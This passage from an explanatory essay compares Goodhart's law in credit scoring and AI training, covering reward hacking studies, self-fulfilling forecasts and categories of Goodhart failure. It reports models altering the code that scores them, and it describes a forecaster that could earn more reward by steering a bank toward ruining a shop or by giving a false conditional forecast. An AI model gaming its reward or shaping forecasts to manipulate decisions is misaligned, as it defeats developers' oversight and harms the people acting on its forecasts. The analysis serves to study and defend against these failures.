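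Training also searches for high scores far more systematically than borrowers do. People in the Nairobi experiment often guessed wrongly about hidden rules, but reinforcement learning can raise a score without anyone working out the rules. The training program scores each attempt and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, even if nobody understands why they scored well. Keeping the formula secret therefore protects a reward from gaming much less than it protects a credit score.

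Consistent with this, Thaman found exploits in 0.6 percent of DeepSeek-V3's runs and 13.9 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The two models began from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to frequent hacking, since the two Claude models that showed no exploits on the standard tasks were trained partly with it.

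A developer therefore can't use the size of the effects in Nairobi to predict how much reward hacking will occur. The experimental method carries over better. Björkegren and colleagues judged each rule by its accuracy after people had responded to it, and a developer can likewise judge a reward model by the answers an AI model gives after being trained against it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

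An AI system's forecasts can cause a different problem if people act on them. Suppose a bank uses a system to estimate how likely a shop is to fail within a year. If the estimate is 40 percent, the bank keeps lending and the shop has a 40 percent chance of failing. If the estimate is 95 percent, the bank withdraws its credit and the chance rises to 95 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once the bank acted on it.

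Suppose developers reward the system with the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. This rewards honesty when the forecast can't affect the outcome. But here the first forecast would score −0.67 on average and the second −0.20, where zero is perfect. The system would get a higher reward by ruining the shop, because ruin is easier to predict. The pessimistic lender in the earlier pricing example also made its forecast come true, but it didn't choose that forecast for its effect.

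Training on old records doesn't directly reward a system for influencing events to make its forecasts more accurate, since its forecasts can't change events that have already happened. The danger is greatest if the system predicts what each possible forecast would cause and picks the one with the best expected score. Competition could have a similar effect if companies keep whichever system looks most accurate. A system might also carry over what it learned from old records in which other people's forecasts changed events.

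The bank could instead ask for a forecast under each decision before choosing. This doesn't remove the incentive if there is only one forecaster. The system could falsely forecast a 99 percent chance that the shop will fail if the bank keeps lending, and truthfully forecast a 95 percent chance if it withdraws. The bank would withdraw, and nobody would find out that the first forecast was false.

One proposed remedy is to use two forecasting systems and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither system gains by steering the bank towards it. In theory, the bank will then choose its best option if both systems have the same information and it follows suitable rules for acting on their forecasts. If one system has more information about certain outcomes, it can gain by steering the bank towards them. The reward-hacking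 experiments described above did not test for this kind of influence, so they do not show how often it occurs.

### One law or several mechanisms

Some researchers treat all these failures as a single problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal it stands for, which is the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, optimizing the measure further stops helping, and in the strong form it does harm.

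A reward model might overrate one answer in a million by an enormous amount. A developer who picks the highest-rated of ten answers will probably never see such an answer, but will probably pick one when choosing among many millions. A lender looking for the busiest wallets could similarly end up with fraudsters instead of the best traders. The same mathematics applies to both cases, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

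Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that using one name for several mechanisms obscures the differences between them. They distinguish four mechanisms, which the table illustrates with examples from lending and training.

| Type | What goes wrong | In lending | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for error | Some top-scoring applicants were just lucky | The top-scoring answer is partly one the reward model overrates |
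| Extremal | The relationship changes at unusual values | People who repay KSh500 may not repay KSh50,000 | Answers grow longer than any in the comparisons |
| Causal | The decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link | A lender adds money to wallets because high balances predict repayment | Developers reward length because informative answers tend to be long |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | Cousins send the same money back and forth | A model rewrites the program that scores it |

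The distinction helps explain the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Suppose a reward equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean will then average 2 points above the mean in true quality. The improvement is smaller than the reward indicates, but answers with higher rewards are still better on average. Regressional error of this kind can't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal error, which occurs when training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

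They thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. Thaman's later tests found models altering scoring code, which looks more like the adversarial type. But Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that category for agents whose goals differ from the decision-maker's, and altering the code doesn't by itself show that a model has goals. The model might just be repeating an action that earned a reward in training.

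Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, study the version of the problem closest to credit scoring. They model a statistician who fits a rule to unmanipulated data and then applies it to people who can change their features at a known cost. Like Björkegren and colleagues, they allow for people's responses when fitting the rule. The rule needs a lower intercept if the cost depends on the absolute change in a feature, and smaller weights if it depends on the percentage change.

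Part of Hennessy and Goodhart's result favours the single-problem view. When the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the change, gaming inflates scores in proportion to the sum of the model's squared weights. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, already penalizes that sum to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. The result therefore connects a standard defence against random error with one against deliberate manipulation. But their corrections still require people who change their features at a cost, and nobody does this when an applicant is lucky or an answer is overrated.

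The single-problem view is a useful warning that any imperfect measure may fail when it is optimized, but choosing a remedy requires knowing the mechanism. Regressional error is the easiest to handle, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, because a decision-maker can estimate how much of a high score is likely to be luck and discount it. Gao and colleagues calculate that refreshing the reward model reduces extremal error but leaves regressional error unchanged. Neither remedy stops a model that can edit its own scoring program, so developers have to take away its access to that program.
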